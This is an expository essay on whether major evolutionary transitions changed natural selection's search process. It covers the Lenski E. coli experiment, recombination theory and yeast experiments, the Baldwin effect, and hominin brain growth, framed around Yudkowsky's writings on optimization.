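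The slowdown has a well-tested cause. When researchers put the same beneficial mutation into a poorly adapted strain and a well-adapted one, the well-adapted strain gains less fitness (McDonald 2019, *Microbial Experimental Evolution*). *Evolution of clonal populations approaching a fitness peak* reports that the bacteria still accumulated mutations at a roughly constant rate over the first 20,000 generations, even as fitness gains shrank, and that most of the mutations that took over were beneficial. The optimizer therefore kept establishing improvements at about the same rate, but each tended to add less fitness.

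The optimizer itself changed somewhat. Half of the populations evolved higher mutation rates, typically by about a hundredfold, which altered how they generated variation. By the figures above, that would be about 0.1 errors per copy, still under the error threshold. These populations improved only slightly faster than the others, and several later evolved lower mutation rates. Lenski attributes this to a trade-off, since a higher rate produces more offspring with beneficial mutations but also more with harmful ones. Another population had many insertions from a mobile stretch of DNA, and its fitness was the lowest of the nine at every measurement. Lenski and colleagues suspect that the insertions and the low fitness are connected but have not proved it.

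The experiment's largest innovation arose in a population that did not have a raised mutation rate at the time. At about 31,000 generations, this population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the flasks from the start but that *E. coli* normally cannot use in the presence of oxygen. The change required a DNA rearrangement that switched on an existing transport protein, along with other mutations that made efficient growth on citrate possible. This is a small case of what Yudkowsky describes, where one innovation makes another possible while the search method stays the same. The citrate eaters reached a population density about four times higher, but in the ten-million example above, a fourfold larger population would adapt only about 17% faster.

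The experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 (Michigan State University, 2025) and has since returned to Michigan. The count restarted at 82,000 generations on 10 September (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*).

### Which major transitions changed the optimizer

Bacteria evolving in a flask show what selection does within one epoch. The standard list of larger steps is in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They chose steps that changed how organisms store and pass on hereditary information, or that joined formerly independent units into a new kind of individual. They did not use Yudkowsky's distinction, but one can apply it to each step by asking whether the step changed how variation arises, what selection compares, or how faithfully the winners are preserved.

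| Before → after | What changed | Optimizer or organism? |
|---|---|---|
| Free molecules → molecules in compartments | Selection compares groups of molecules | Optimizer, arguably |
| Separate genes → chromosomes | Genes pass on as a set | Optimizer, arguably |
| RNA as gene and enzyme → DNA genes and protein enzymes | More accurate copying and better enzymes | Both |
| Bacterial cells → cells with nuclei and organelles | Larger and more complex cells | Mostly organism |
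| Asexual clones → sexual populations | Offspring combine two parents' genes | Optimizer |
| Single cells → animals, plants and fungi | Cells specialise | Organism |
| Solitary animals → colonies with sterile castes | Individuals specialise | Organism |
| Primate societies → human societies with language | People pass on what they learn | Starts a second optimizer, culture |

Bodies and colonies could also be said to change what selection compares, as compartments do, but the change depends on whether the units being united are alike. Szathmáry's 2015 revision, *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, emphasises this distinction between transitions that unite similar units, such as the genetically identical cells of a body, and those that unite different units, such as the separate genes in an early compartment. When identical cells form a body, selection still compares the same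 genomes, now with larger products, whereas a compartment of different genes lets selection compare combinations that did not previously share a fate.

Szathmáry's revision also shortens the list by two. It drops the separate entry for sex, Yudkowsky's clearest example of a change of optimizer, because Szathmáry treats the origin of sex as part of the origin of complex cells. This does not refute Yudkowsky, since the list tracks new kinds of individuals and ways of storing information, but it means the list cannot be used as an independent count of his cases.

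The count also depends on how strict the rule is. Sex is the only clear case among the seven biological entries if the rule requires a change to the basic cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, but nearly all of them qualify if a large expansion of the designs evolution can reach is enough.

### Cells and DNA

Yudkowsky calls it a matter of taste whether cells count as a change of optimizer, but adds that anyone who counts sex as one should count cells too, because a cell's boundary makes the molecules inside it live or die together. If a molecule makes something useful in open water, its neighbours benefit as much as it does, including those that only copy themselves. A boundary keeps the benefit with the molecules that produced it.

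In an experiment Lenski mentions, Sol Spiegelman let RNA from a virus that infects bacteria replicate in a cell-free medium, with the copying enzyme supplied. The RNA evolved into a much shorter molecule. It no longer had to build a virus or infect anything, so selection favoured whatever copied fastest. This is a good reason to count cells as a change of optimizer, because a cell boundary allows selection to favour a gene for what it does as well as for how quickly it copies.

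DNA is harder still to classify. RNA enzymes have to act both as machines and as templates for their own copying, and a good shape for one job may be a poor shape for the other. Once DNA stored the information and proteins did most of the chemical work, each could specialise, and a vast range of new designs became possible. Yudkowsky suggests that perhaps anything that changes the search this drastically should count as a change to the optimizer, though he notes that his abstractions are already breaking down. This suggestion would conflict with his treatment of multicellular bodies, which he leaves on the object level even though he says they also opened a huge new region of designs.

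Copying accuracy is a firmer reason to count DNA as a change of optimizer. By the error threshold, a thousandfold drop in the error rate allows a genome a thousand times longer, so selection could preserve far more design. But better copying can also slow adaptation, because it reduces the supply of beneficial mutations. In the ten-million example, cutting U to a tenth halves the speed of adaptation. DNA may therefore have raised the limit on complexity while slowing the improvement of a given genome.

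## Whether sexual recombination sped up adaptation

Sex is easier to study than other early changes of optimizer because some living species reproduce both with and without it. Yeast cells usually multiply by dividing, but they can also mate and form spores, each with a mixture of two parents' genes. Researchers can therefore evolve sexual and asexual populations of the same yeast side by side to see which adapts faster.

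Yudkowsky expected sex to speed up adaptation and increase complexity. Both theory and experiments bear on faster adaptation, but the case for greater complexity rests almost entirely on theory.

### How recombination could help

Ronald Fisher in 1930 and Hermann Muller in 1932 described the best-known advantage of sexual recombination, which is that it lets populations escape clonal interference. When carriers of two different beneficial mutations mate, some of their offspring inherit both, so neither mutation has to be lost.

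In the earlier example of ten million asexual organisms, only about one in 300 of the surviving beneficial mutations spread through the whole population. If recombination made each mutation's fate fully independent of the others, nearly all of the surviving mutations would do so, and adaptation would be about 300 times faster. For a population of 100,000, the same formulas give only about a sevenfold speed-up. Both figures are upper limits, because genes close together on a chromosome tend to stay together even in sexual species.

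Recombination can also move a beneficial mutation into genomes with fewer harmful ones, which Joel Peck called the "ruby in the rubbish" effect in 1994. Without recombination, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% will be lost if it arises in a genome whose harmful mutations lower fitness by 4%, because that lineage will die out. If the mutation raises fitness by 5%, the lineage will spread with a net advantage of only 1%, and the harmful mutations will spread with it.

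### When sex makes no difference

In 1968 John Maynard Smith described a population in which sex does not speed up adaptation at all. Suppose mutation A multiplies an organism's number of offspring by 1 + s, mutation B multiplies it by 1 + t, and an organism with both gets both multipliers. Write x for the frequency of each combination, with lower-case letters for the unmutated versions. The association between the mutations is then

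D = x(AB) × x(ab) − x(Ab) × x(aB)

Recombination moves D towards zero. If D is already zero, the mutations occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and shuffling them changes nothing. One generation of selection turns D into

D′ = D (1 + s)(1 + t) ÷ w²

where w is the population's average fitness. If D starts at zero, it stays at zero, so the sexual and asexual populations evolve identically.

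The argument holds only for an enormous population. If A and B each occur in one organism per million, one organism per trillion will have both by chance. A population of a billion will probably contain no such organism, so an asexual lineage has to wait for a second mutation, while a sexual population can combine the two by mating. The advantage Fisher and Muller described therefore depends on populations being finite.

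Maynard Smith's case also depends on the fitness effects of mutations A and B multiplying. If the two work much better together than separately, selection builds up the AB combination and recombination breaks it apart, which can slow adaptation.

### MacKay's model and Worden's limit

In a 1999 preprint and a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay estimated how much sex speeds up the accumulation of genetic information. His model genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives to breed.

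Suppose G is 1,000,000 and the genomes start random. The average organism has 500,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 500. The fitter half of a bell-shaped distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 400 good positions. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genomes, which leaves the average unchanged but restores much of the spread, so the next round can add roughly 300 more. MacKay puts the gain on the order of √G bits per generation, which is 1,000 for this genome.

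Without recombination, new variation comes only from mutation, which on average makes a well-adapted genome worse. MacKay found that an asexual population gains at most about one bit per generation, so it would need about half a million generations to acquire the missing 500,000 good positions, compared with a few thousand for a sexual one.

Robert Worden had published a much lower limit in 1995, which he holds applies with or without sex. He defends it against MacKay in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). Worden measures information in a species' traits rather than its DNA. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while all the members of another have blue, the second species has one more bit. He argues that if each pair has n offspring on average, the species gains less than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run. This limit is one bit for four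 offspring and three bits for sixteen. It covers all the species' traits together, so a single organ such as the brain typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

Worden's main objection to MacKay is that fitness is not a sum of separate contributions from each position in a sequence. A protein's fold depends on its whole sequence, so swapping a good position for another good position elsewhere would not leave it equally useful. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme fails, so he says fitness is at least a product of the enzymes' contributions, not a sum.

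Worden's point that fitness effects multiply rather than add matters less than he supposes. MacKay's model keeps the fitter half of the organisms, so only their ranking matters. If each good position multiplied fitness by 1.01, organisms with more good positions would still rank higher, and the model would run exactly as before. Worden's objection is much stronger where the same change helps in one genome and harms in another.

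Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show how much such interactions matter, using a standard model in which a population starts from a random genome and accepts beneficial mutations until no single change can improve it. If positions do not interact, selection eventually finds the best genome, changing about 75% of the positions. If every position affects every other, evolution stops after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations, where L is the genome's length. For a bacterium with five million positions, that is about 17 mutations. Real genomes fall between these extremes, and the model does not include sex, but it shows that MacKay's result depends heavily on the additive assumption.

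Worden gives an example in which a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. He divides its evolution into ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. A four-bit variant occurs by chance in about one organism in 16, and he estimates that it needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. The ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, which gives 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can think of no way sex would speed up the spread of a fitter variant.

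Worden is right about a single variant, but recombination helps by letting many variants spread at the same time. If the ten stages in his example were independent, a sexual population could complete them all in roughly 130 generations, a rate of 0.3 bits per generation. His example rules this out by making each stage wait for the one before. That assumption is reasonable for an organ whose parts depend on one another, but much less so for changes to the immune system, the coat and the gut, which can usually proceed together.

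### A simulation that disagreed with its author

Yudkowsky at first relied on Worden's limit. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he combined it with the rule of "one mutation, one death", which holds that removing each harmful mutation takes, on average, one failure to survive or reproduce. He estimated selection in mammals at about one bit per generation and copying errors at about one per hundred million bases. On those figures, selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

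He then wrote a simulation to check the argument. Each pair of parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. With a 10% chance of mutation at each position, the population maintained 20 bits, not the 10 he expected. He also tested MacKay's claim by lengthening the genome, but the amount of information did not grow with the square root of genome length.

The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and ran it with 1,000 organisms and mutation rates between 3% and 14%. The number of good positions that the population maintained was proportional to 1/u², where u is the chance of mutation at each position. Dai pointed out that one of MacKay's equations predicts this.

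A short calculation shows why the result doesn't depend on genome length. Suppose organisms have k good positions on average in a much longer genome. Mutation destroys about uk of them each generation. Among sexual offspring, the spread in the number of good positions is about √k, so selection restores a number proportional to √k. Losses and gains balance when uk is proportional to √k, which means k is proportional to 1/u². Once the genome exceeds this size, lengthening it doesn't change k. MacKay's √G describes how fast a population improves when it has variation across the whole genome, whereas Yudkowsky was measuring how much a population could maintain against mutation.

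In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky accepts that his bound failed. He traces the flaw to inferring from "one mutation, one death" that one death removes only one mutation. Organisms with many harmful mutations are more likely to lose the competition, so each death can remove several. He still believes some limit exists, partly because the human genome turned out to have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes.

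Another reader reran the program without sex. The population kept about 6 bits at a mutation rate of 10%, 12 or 13 at 5%, and 27 at 2.5%. Each halving of the mutation rate only doubled the information, as the "one mutation, one death" argument predicts. At 10%, sex with random mating raised the amount from about 6 bits to 20.

### How much complexity sex can maintain

Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* defines the limit more rigorously by imagining a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations and then releases them, and a colleague outside catches one and reads its genome. The number of bits she can send this way is the amount of information that selection can put into a single genome. This definition excludes information produced by random drift, and it does not require anyone to know in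 advance which bases are good.

Watkins calculates this capacity for a population in balance between mutation and selection. It is about 0.11/u² bits for a sexual population with a very long genome and at most of the order of (log N)/u for an asexual one, where u is the mutation rate and N is the population size. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, a sexual population can maintain about 115,000 bits if it has more than roughly 250 members. An asexual population would have to be impossibly large to match this, because its capacity grows only with the logarithm of N.

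In the 2008 debate, a commenter who signed himself Jeff put MacKay's version of this contrast to Yudkowsky, along with his figures for the number of errors a population can tolerate:

| | Mutation only | With recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation (MacKay) | up to about 1 bit | of the order of √G bits |
| Tolerable errors per genome per generation (MacKay) | about 1 | of the order of √G |
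| Information that selection can maintain (Watkins) | of the order of (log N)/u bits | about 0.11/u² bits |

If these models are even roughly right, sex relaxed the error threshold that limits asexual genomes. Watkins's model makes assumptions that favor sex, however. It mixes genes from the entire parent population into each child, although his simulations with two parents also gave sex a large advantage at low mutation rates. It also gives every position an equal and independent effect. The highest capacity requires spreading the information over a genome so long that selection barely influences any single position. Watkins suggests that some of the apparently useless DNA in sexual species might store information this way, but this is speculation.

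### Why the estimates of speed disagree

MacKay and Worden disagree partly about what counts as a bit. Dai illustrated the problem with a student who takes a 100-question true-or-false test without knowing any answers. A friend who has seen the answer key can send her only one bit. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer throughout, her expected score rises from 50 to about 54. One bit can add about four correct answers on average because she does not know which of her answers are correct.

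MacKay counts good positions, but by Watkins's formula the 400 gained in the first generation of the million-position example are worth only about half a bit. The value in bits grows with the square of the excess of good positions, so later gains are worth much more. At 300 positions per generation, a hundred generations would produce an excess of 30,000, worth about 2,600 bits. The average, 26 bits per generation, is far below √G but well above Worden's limit, so in this model sex breaks the limit even under a strict measure of information.

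The remaining difference comes from assumptions about variation, interactions and selection. MacKay starts with good and bad versions of every position already in the population, so selection never has to wait for a useful mutation. He also assumes that the effects of positions add up and that the less fit half always fails to breed. Worden's long-run average has to include the time populations spend waiting for new variants and for one stage to finish before another begins. Worden admits that his 1995 derivation was not rigorous. Dai also criticised its treatment of sex, quoting a passage in which Worden offers only a "powerful plausibility argument" that exchanging parts of chromosomes cannot break the limit.

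Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general bound on how fast selection can accumulate information per generation, without choosing between these two models. They also find that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when its effect on each position is weak. This result is relevant to traits such as height, which depend on many genes with small effects. For such traits, MacKay's picture of many small changes spreading at once is more realistic than Worden's example of a new organ. But neither calculation shows how much sex speeds up adaptation in a living population.

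### What happened in the laboratory

Nick Colegrave's 2002 paper, *Sex releases the speed limit on evolution*, tested whether the advantage of sex depends on population size. As populations of a single-celled alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, adapted to new conditions, sex had a marked effect in large populations and little effect in small ones. Fisher and Muller's mechanism implies this, because few beneficial mutations spread at the same time in a small population, so they rarely compete. In 2004, Art Poon and Lin Chao found the opposite pattern in a virus that infects bacteria, where recombination helped small populations more. Small populations accumulate harmful mutations by chance, so recombination has more damage to undo.

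In 2005 Matthew Goddard, Charles Godfray and Austin Burt engineered yeast strains that differed only in whether they could reproduce sexually. Over about 300 generations in a harsh environment, the growth rate of the sexual yeast rose by 94% and that of the asexual yeast by 80%. In a mild environment the two did not differ measurably. In 2012 Gray and Goddard also varied the mutation rate, and concluded that sex helped by separating beneficial mutations from harmful ones.

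Tim Cooper's 2007 study used *E. coli*, which does not have sex in the ordinary sense. He gave some populations a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can move between cells and carry pieces of the chromosome with it. The resulting recombination sped up adaptation, and the effect was about three times larger in populations with a high mutation rate, where more beneficial mutations were competing. One beneficial mutation also took longer to spread in populations without recombination. George Peabody and colleagues (2017) engineered *E. coli* that could exchange genes continuously. The populations with both recombination and a raised mutation rate adapted best, and the team identified a mating event that had combined two beneficial mutations in one cell.

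These studies mostly measured growth or fitness, so they only partly showed how the genome changed. In *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016) tracked the mutations themselves. They evolved six sexual and twelve asexual yeast populations of around 100,000 cells each for about 1,000 generations. The sexual populations mated every 90 generations, 11 times in all. The team used drug resistance and nutrient markers to make sure that cells had mated, and checked that the mating procedure itself did not explain the difference in adaptation.

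The sexual populations gained significantly more fitness than the asexual ones, although neither group gained more than about 20%. The researchers then sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations and found an average of 44 new mutations per population. In the asexual populations, groups of unrelated mutations rose and fell in frequency together because they were in the same genomes. Mutations that altered a protein were about as likely to take over as mutations that did not, which suggests that selection did not efficiently favor beneficial mutations over neutral ones. In the sexual populations, fewer mutations took over, and nearly all of them altered a protein.

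McDonald and colleagues also measured the effects of individual mutations. Every group of mutations that took over an asexual population contained at least one beneficial mutation, but some groups also carried significantly harmful ones. The team found no harmful mutation that had taken over a sexual population. One apparent exception, a mutation in the gene MET2, reduced fitness in the ancestor but raised it in an evolved strain. This is a small example of the interactions Worden had in mind, and here they did not prevent sex from speeding up adaptation.

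The experiment supports both mechanisms, and it gives the best evidence that sex changes the optimizer. The sexual and asexual yeast had the same mutation rate, yet different kinds of mutation took over in each. Mating once every 90 generations was enough to produce the difference.

All of these gains are far smaller than the 300-fold theoretical maximum for ten million organisms. In Goddard's harsh environment, the sexual yeast improved only about 1.2 times as much as the asexual yeast. Small populations and infrequent mating explain some of the shortfall from the maximum. Fitness gains may also understate how many more beneficial mutations the sexual populations accumulated, because a new mutation tends to add less fitness to a well-adapted strain. Even so, the experiments do not show that sex sped up adaptation by orders of magnitude.

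### Existing variation and easy environments

Most of these experiments began with genetically identical organisms, so adaptation had to wait for new mutations. Wild sexual populations already contain a great deal of variation. In 2018, Katya Kosheleva and Michael Desai studied 18 yeast populations that began with many genetic differences and mated at different rates. The asexual populations adapted quickly at first as the best existing genomes took over, but this used up their variation. The sexual populations kept adapting by gradually separating good variants from the bad ones around them. A comparison over a short period could therefore miss much of the benefit of sex.

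Linder, Zabanavar and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes*, started from a mixture of 18 yeast strains. They exposed populations to 16 chemical challenges for 12 weeks, or about 200 generations, and forced them to mate every week. In the populations they analysed in detail, growth rates under six chemical stresses rose 3.4-fold to 6.7-fold. Growth in an ordinary laboratory medium did not improve and may have fallen slightly.

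These gains are much larger than the roughly 70% that Lenski's asexual bacteria achieved in 50,000 generations, and the authors suggest that recombination and existing variation account for the difference. They rightly call this inference weak, because the experiments used different species and environments, and the stressed yeast grew very slowly at first, so they had far more room to improve. The result in the ordinary medium is more useful here. It agrees with Goddard's result in the mild environment, where selection was weak and sex therefore had little adaptation to speed up.

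### Dating the first sexual organisms

Eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, include animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled species. All their major branches share the genes for meiosis, the type of cell division that shuffles two parents' genes, so their last common ancestor probably reproduced sexually. Most estimates of when it lived fall between about 1 billion and 1.9 billion years ago.

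The oldest widely accepted fossil evidence of sex is *Bangiomorpha*, a red alga from Arctic Canada. In 2000 the palaeontologist Nicholas Butterfield described filaments with different kinds of spores, which he interpreted as male and female. He estimated that the fossil was about 1.2 billion years old, but later dating reduced this to about 1.05 billion. This is a minimum age for sex, because earlier sexual organisms may have left no recognisable trace.

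The fossil record does not show evolution speeding up soon after sex began. Geologists call the interval from about 1.8 billion to 0.8 billion years ago the "boring billion", because the climate and ocean chemistry seem to have changed little and new forms of life appeared slowly. Large animals do not appear until about 575 million years ago, nearly half a billion years after *Bangiomorpha* and perhaps more than a billion years after the first sexual eukaryotes. Hanson's case against Yudkowsky relies on gaps like this one.

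The delay does not refute the claim that sex sped up adaptation. Low oxygen or scarce nutrients may have kept organisms small however quickly they evolved. Much of the adaptation may also have been in cell chemistry, and fossils of single cells preserve little of it. But these explanations weaken Yudkowsky's argument somewhat. If oxygen, rather than the optimizer's speed, determined when large animals appeared, sex was at most one of several conditions for the later burst of new forms.

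The effect of sex is also hard to separate from the effects of the eukaryotic cell in which it arose. Eukaryotes acquired a nucleus, internal compartments and mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, before their last common ancestor lived, but biologists do not know the exact order. If eukaryotes did evolve faster than bacteria, nobody could tell from the fossils alone how much of the difference came from sex.

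### What bacteria had already

Comparing sexual populations with strictly asexual ones probably exaggerates the change that took place in nature, because many bacteria take up loose DNA from their surroundings, receive it from viruses or pass it to one another on plasmids. Cooper's experiment shows that this kind of exchange can speed up adaptation in much the same way as sex.

Bacterial exchange usually moves a short stretch of DNA in one direction, whereas meiosis reshuffles whole genomes. Exchange can therefore save a few beneficial mutations from being lost, but it does not routinely let selection act on each gene independently of its neighbours. It does let a bacterium acquire a complete gene from a distant species, such as one for antibiotic resistance, which animals rarely do. The arrival of sex was thus a change from occasional, partial recombination to regular recombination across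 the genome. Because Lenski's bacteria cannot exchange genes, they are a poor model of life just before sex, though a good one of the simplest asexual optimizer.

### Why speed cannot explain the origin of sex

Faster evolution helps a population over many generations, but a gene for sex has to survive in the meantime. In species with males, a female who clones herself produces only daughters, while a sexual female typically puts half her effort into sons. All else being equal, the clones double their share of the population each generation while they are rare. Early sexual organisms probably had no separate males and females and so avoided this disadvantage, but they still had to spend time finding mates. Recombination also breaks up combinations of genes that already work well.

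In the experiment by Linder and colleagues, selection acted against sex. They tried to force the yeast to mate every week, but asexual cheaters, which avoided the mating cycle, took over about half of the populations. Only 106 of the 221 sequenced populations appeared to remain sexual. Cheaters were more common under the chemicals that slowed growth the most, even though under those conditions faster adaptation would be most valuable to the population.

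The benefits of sex can outweigh its disadvantages more quickly in some circumstances. Lutz Becks and Aneil Agrawal (2012) studied rotifers, tiny aquatic animals that can reproduce with or without sex. When the rotifers had to adapt to a new environment, they evolved higher rates of sex, and the rates fell again once fitness levelled off. Sexual offspring were less fit on average because recombination had broken up good combinations of genes, but they also varied more. The fittest of them gave sexual lineages an advantage that built up over several generations. A gene for sex can therefore spread along with the successful combinations it helped to create, without selection having any foresight.

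This supports Yudkowsky's view that a better search method spreads by natural selection only when it also benefits its carriers fairly soon. It also helps explain why many single-celled species have sex only occasionally. Yeast form spores when they starve, and *Chlamydomonas* mates when it runs short of nitrogen. Both multiply as clones when conditions are good, so they face the disadvantages of sex only some of the time.

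## Brains and learning within one lifetime

Sex changed how natural selection combines genes, but the test of each combination was still whether its carriers survived and reproduced. A brain lets an animal do some of the search for useful behaviours itself. A rat that presses a lever, gets food and presses the lever again has generated a behaviour, tested it and kept it within a minute. By the earlier calculation, a gene with a 1% advantage needs thousands of generations to spread.

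Learning is a fast optimizing process. Yudkowsky still leaves animal brains out of his list of epochs in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, because what an animal learns is lost when it dies and each species works within a narrow range. Brains changed enormously over hundreds of millions of years, but natural selection made those changes, and what the brains learned added little to them.

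Animals can learn to recognize, seek or avoid a much wider range of things than they can build. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) describes a type of learning so open-ended that no animal could form all the possible associations in its lifetime. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell, build one association on another, and revise them when conditions change. Honey bees and fruit flies show several of these abilities.

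### How learning can steer genetic evolution

Learning might have a lasting effect on a species even if no animal ever taught another. This is the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Suppose a skill is useful in every generation, and some individuals learn it more easily because of their genes. They leave more offspring, so those genes spread. Genes that supply part of the skill at birth shorten the learning further, so they spread too, and eventually animals may be born with the skill their ancestors had to learn. Learning affects which genes spread, but nothing learned enters the genes.

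Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) arrangements is useful. The others are all equally useless, so selection can't favor an arrangement for being nearly right. One gene controls each connection and comes in three versions: 1 (connected), 0 (not connected) and ? (left to learning). An organism repeatedly sets its ? connections at random and stops if it finds the right network.

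The population had 1,000 organisms, and each could make up to 1,000 guesses. According to *How to Shift Bias*, a later paper on the same experiment, each gene started as ? with probability one half, and as 1 or 0 with probability one quarter each. With n guesses left over when an organism succeeded, its fitness was

w = 1 + 19n/1,000

An organism born with the right network scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. One that finds it on the 400th guess scores 12.4. A single 0 makes success impossible, and only about three of the thousand founders would have had none, since 0.75^20 is about 0.3%. But those few could now benefit from being close to the right network, and the closer they were, the sooner they tended to find it.

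Within 50 generations, the wrong versions had disappeared and average fitness had reached about 11.6. Many ? versions remained. An organism with only a few connections left to learn could find the right settings in a few guesses, so fixing them in the genes would have helped little. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They concluded that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as producing a whole new organism, while using far fewer resources.

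They also noted two limits. An organism has to recognize success before it can learn, so that ability must evolve first. The effect also matters only where designs are hard to reach by small, separately useful steps, so they wrote that the Baldwin effect is of little interest to biologists who think most adaptations can be reached by such steps.

Hinton and Nowlan's central comparison turned out to be wrong. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, reran the simulation without learning, and the correct genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up the correct genotype faster than it could spread. But an organism with that genotype has 20 times the fitness of the others, and each mating with a random partner has about a 1 in 19 chance of passing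 the genotype on intact. Twenty matings therefore produce slightly more than one offspring with the correct genotype on average, which is enough for it to spread.

Population size mattered most. A population of about 10,000 non-learners was almost certain to succeed, and one of 100,000 took 28 generations on average, about as long as 1,000 learners. By this reckoning, ten guesses helped as much as one extra organism. Learning made a hard problem easier, but non-learners could also solve it.

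The learners' success also depended on the settings. Together they could make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there were possible networks. If the network has 30 connections and each organism still gets 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners needs more than a thousand generations. Learning can also guide evolution in less extreme cases than Hinton and Nowlan's. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) cites work by Giles Mayley in which it did so on "rugged" landscapes, which have many peaks of different heights.

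There is much less evidence from nature. More than a century after Baldwin's proposal, Santos and colleagues knew of no convincing case. The best candidate they discuss is a population of dark-eyed juncos, small American songbirds, that settled on the coast of California. A flexible breeding season seems to have helped the birds establish themselves, which would be the first half of the Baldwin effect. Nobody had shown the second half, in which the flexible response becomes genetically fixed.

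Even where it works, the Baldwin effect is a poor way to accumulate knowledge. It can only transfer skills that stay useful for many generations, and it eventually turns them into instincts. It is therefore a small exception to Yudkowsky's account. Learning can sometimes speed up natural selection, but the results are still stored in genes and spread only as fast as genes do.

### Learning and the Cambrian explosion

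In *The Transition to Experiencing* (2007), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka suggested that associative learning and the basic consciousness they connect with it may have fuelled the Cambrian explosion. Associative learning means linking one event with another, as when an animal learns that a smell predicts food. It lets an animal exploit a new food or habitat within its own lifetime. It also makes the animal better at hunting and escaping predators, so its prey, predators and rivals have to adapt or die out. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that this led to evolutionary arms races that produced many new forms.

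If this is right, Yudkowsky underrates animal brains, because they would have sped up evolution without storing anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, give the example of a stick insect whose young resemble the ants in whose nest they hatch, and whose adults resemble crumpled leaves. Such detailed disguises could evolve only because other animals could tell a good copy from a poor one. Predators' brains had become part of the natural selection acting on their prey. The example shows the importance of perception more clearly than that of learning, though, since a bird with an inborn ability to recognize insects would also catch the worst-disguised ones.

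The evidence for the proposal is mostly about timing. Jablonka and Ginsburg report that researchers have found open-ended learning in every vertebrate tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Fossils suggest that vertebrates and arthropods first had brains capable of it in the Cambrian, between about 540 and 485 million years ago. But tests of living animals have usually examined the component abilities separately, and Birch and colleagues call the claim that bees and flies have all of them a credible conjecture without hard evidence.

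Simpler associative learning may well be older. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* (2021) places its origin in the earliest bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side from which insects and vertebrates both descend. Learning that began that early cannot by itself explain why the diversification came when it did. Ginsburg and Jablonka could reply that the open-ended form came later and mattered more.

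A close match in time would also not show which came first. Predators and prey could have driven the evolution of better brains, and the oxygen that allowed large animals could have permitted both. Neuroscience News' *Brain-First Hypothesis* describes the biologist Ariel Chipman's proposal that brain evolution supplied genetic toolkits that later lineages reused to build complex bodies. On that view, the brain contributed to the explosion through its genes, regardless of what the animals learned.

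Birch and colleagues concede that experiments cannot test whether learning drove the Cambrian explosion. They propose testing related predictions, for example that the genes behind learning evolved together with those behind active forgetting, which would have protected animals from learning too many false alarms. A positive result would support their history of learning but would not show that learning caused the new body forms. By 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg were calling learning one of the factors behind the explosion, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

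### Three million years of larger brains

The hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, are the clearest case of sustained selection for better brains. *Australopithecus* skulls from a little over three million years ago held about 450 ml, not much more than a chimpanzee's. African *Homo erectus* averaged roughly 850 ml about 1.6 million years ago, and people today average about 1,350 ml. These figures are rounded, and individual skulls vary widely.

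Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this history to develop his earlier argument that gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. He puts the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years and that from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at only 1.8 million. These are three named fossils, and the steps between them may not be equal, but he replies that brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires all seem to improve at a steady or slightly increasing pace.

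For brain size, that impression depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or proportional terms. By the figures above, hominin brains gained about 400 ml in the first 1.6 million years and 500 ml in the next 1.6 million, a slight acceleration. Proportionally, they grew by nearly 90% and then by about 60%, a slowdown. Neither pattern looks like exponentially rising difficulty, but the record does not show that progress was getting easier either.

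A second argument concerns energy, since the human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking had little value, selection would favor a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses. Hominin brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, but he says this reveals very little about how much more.

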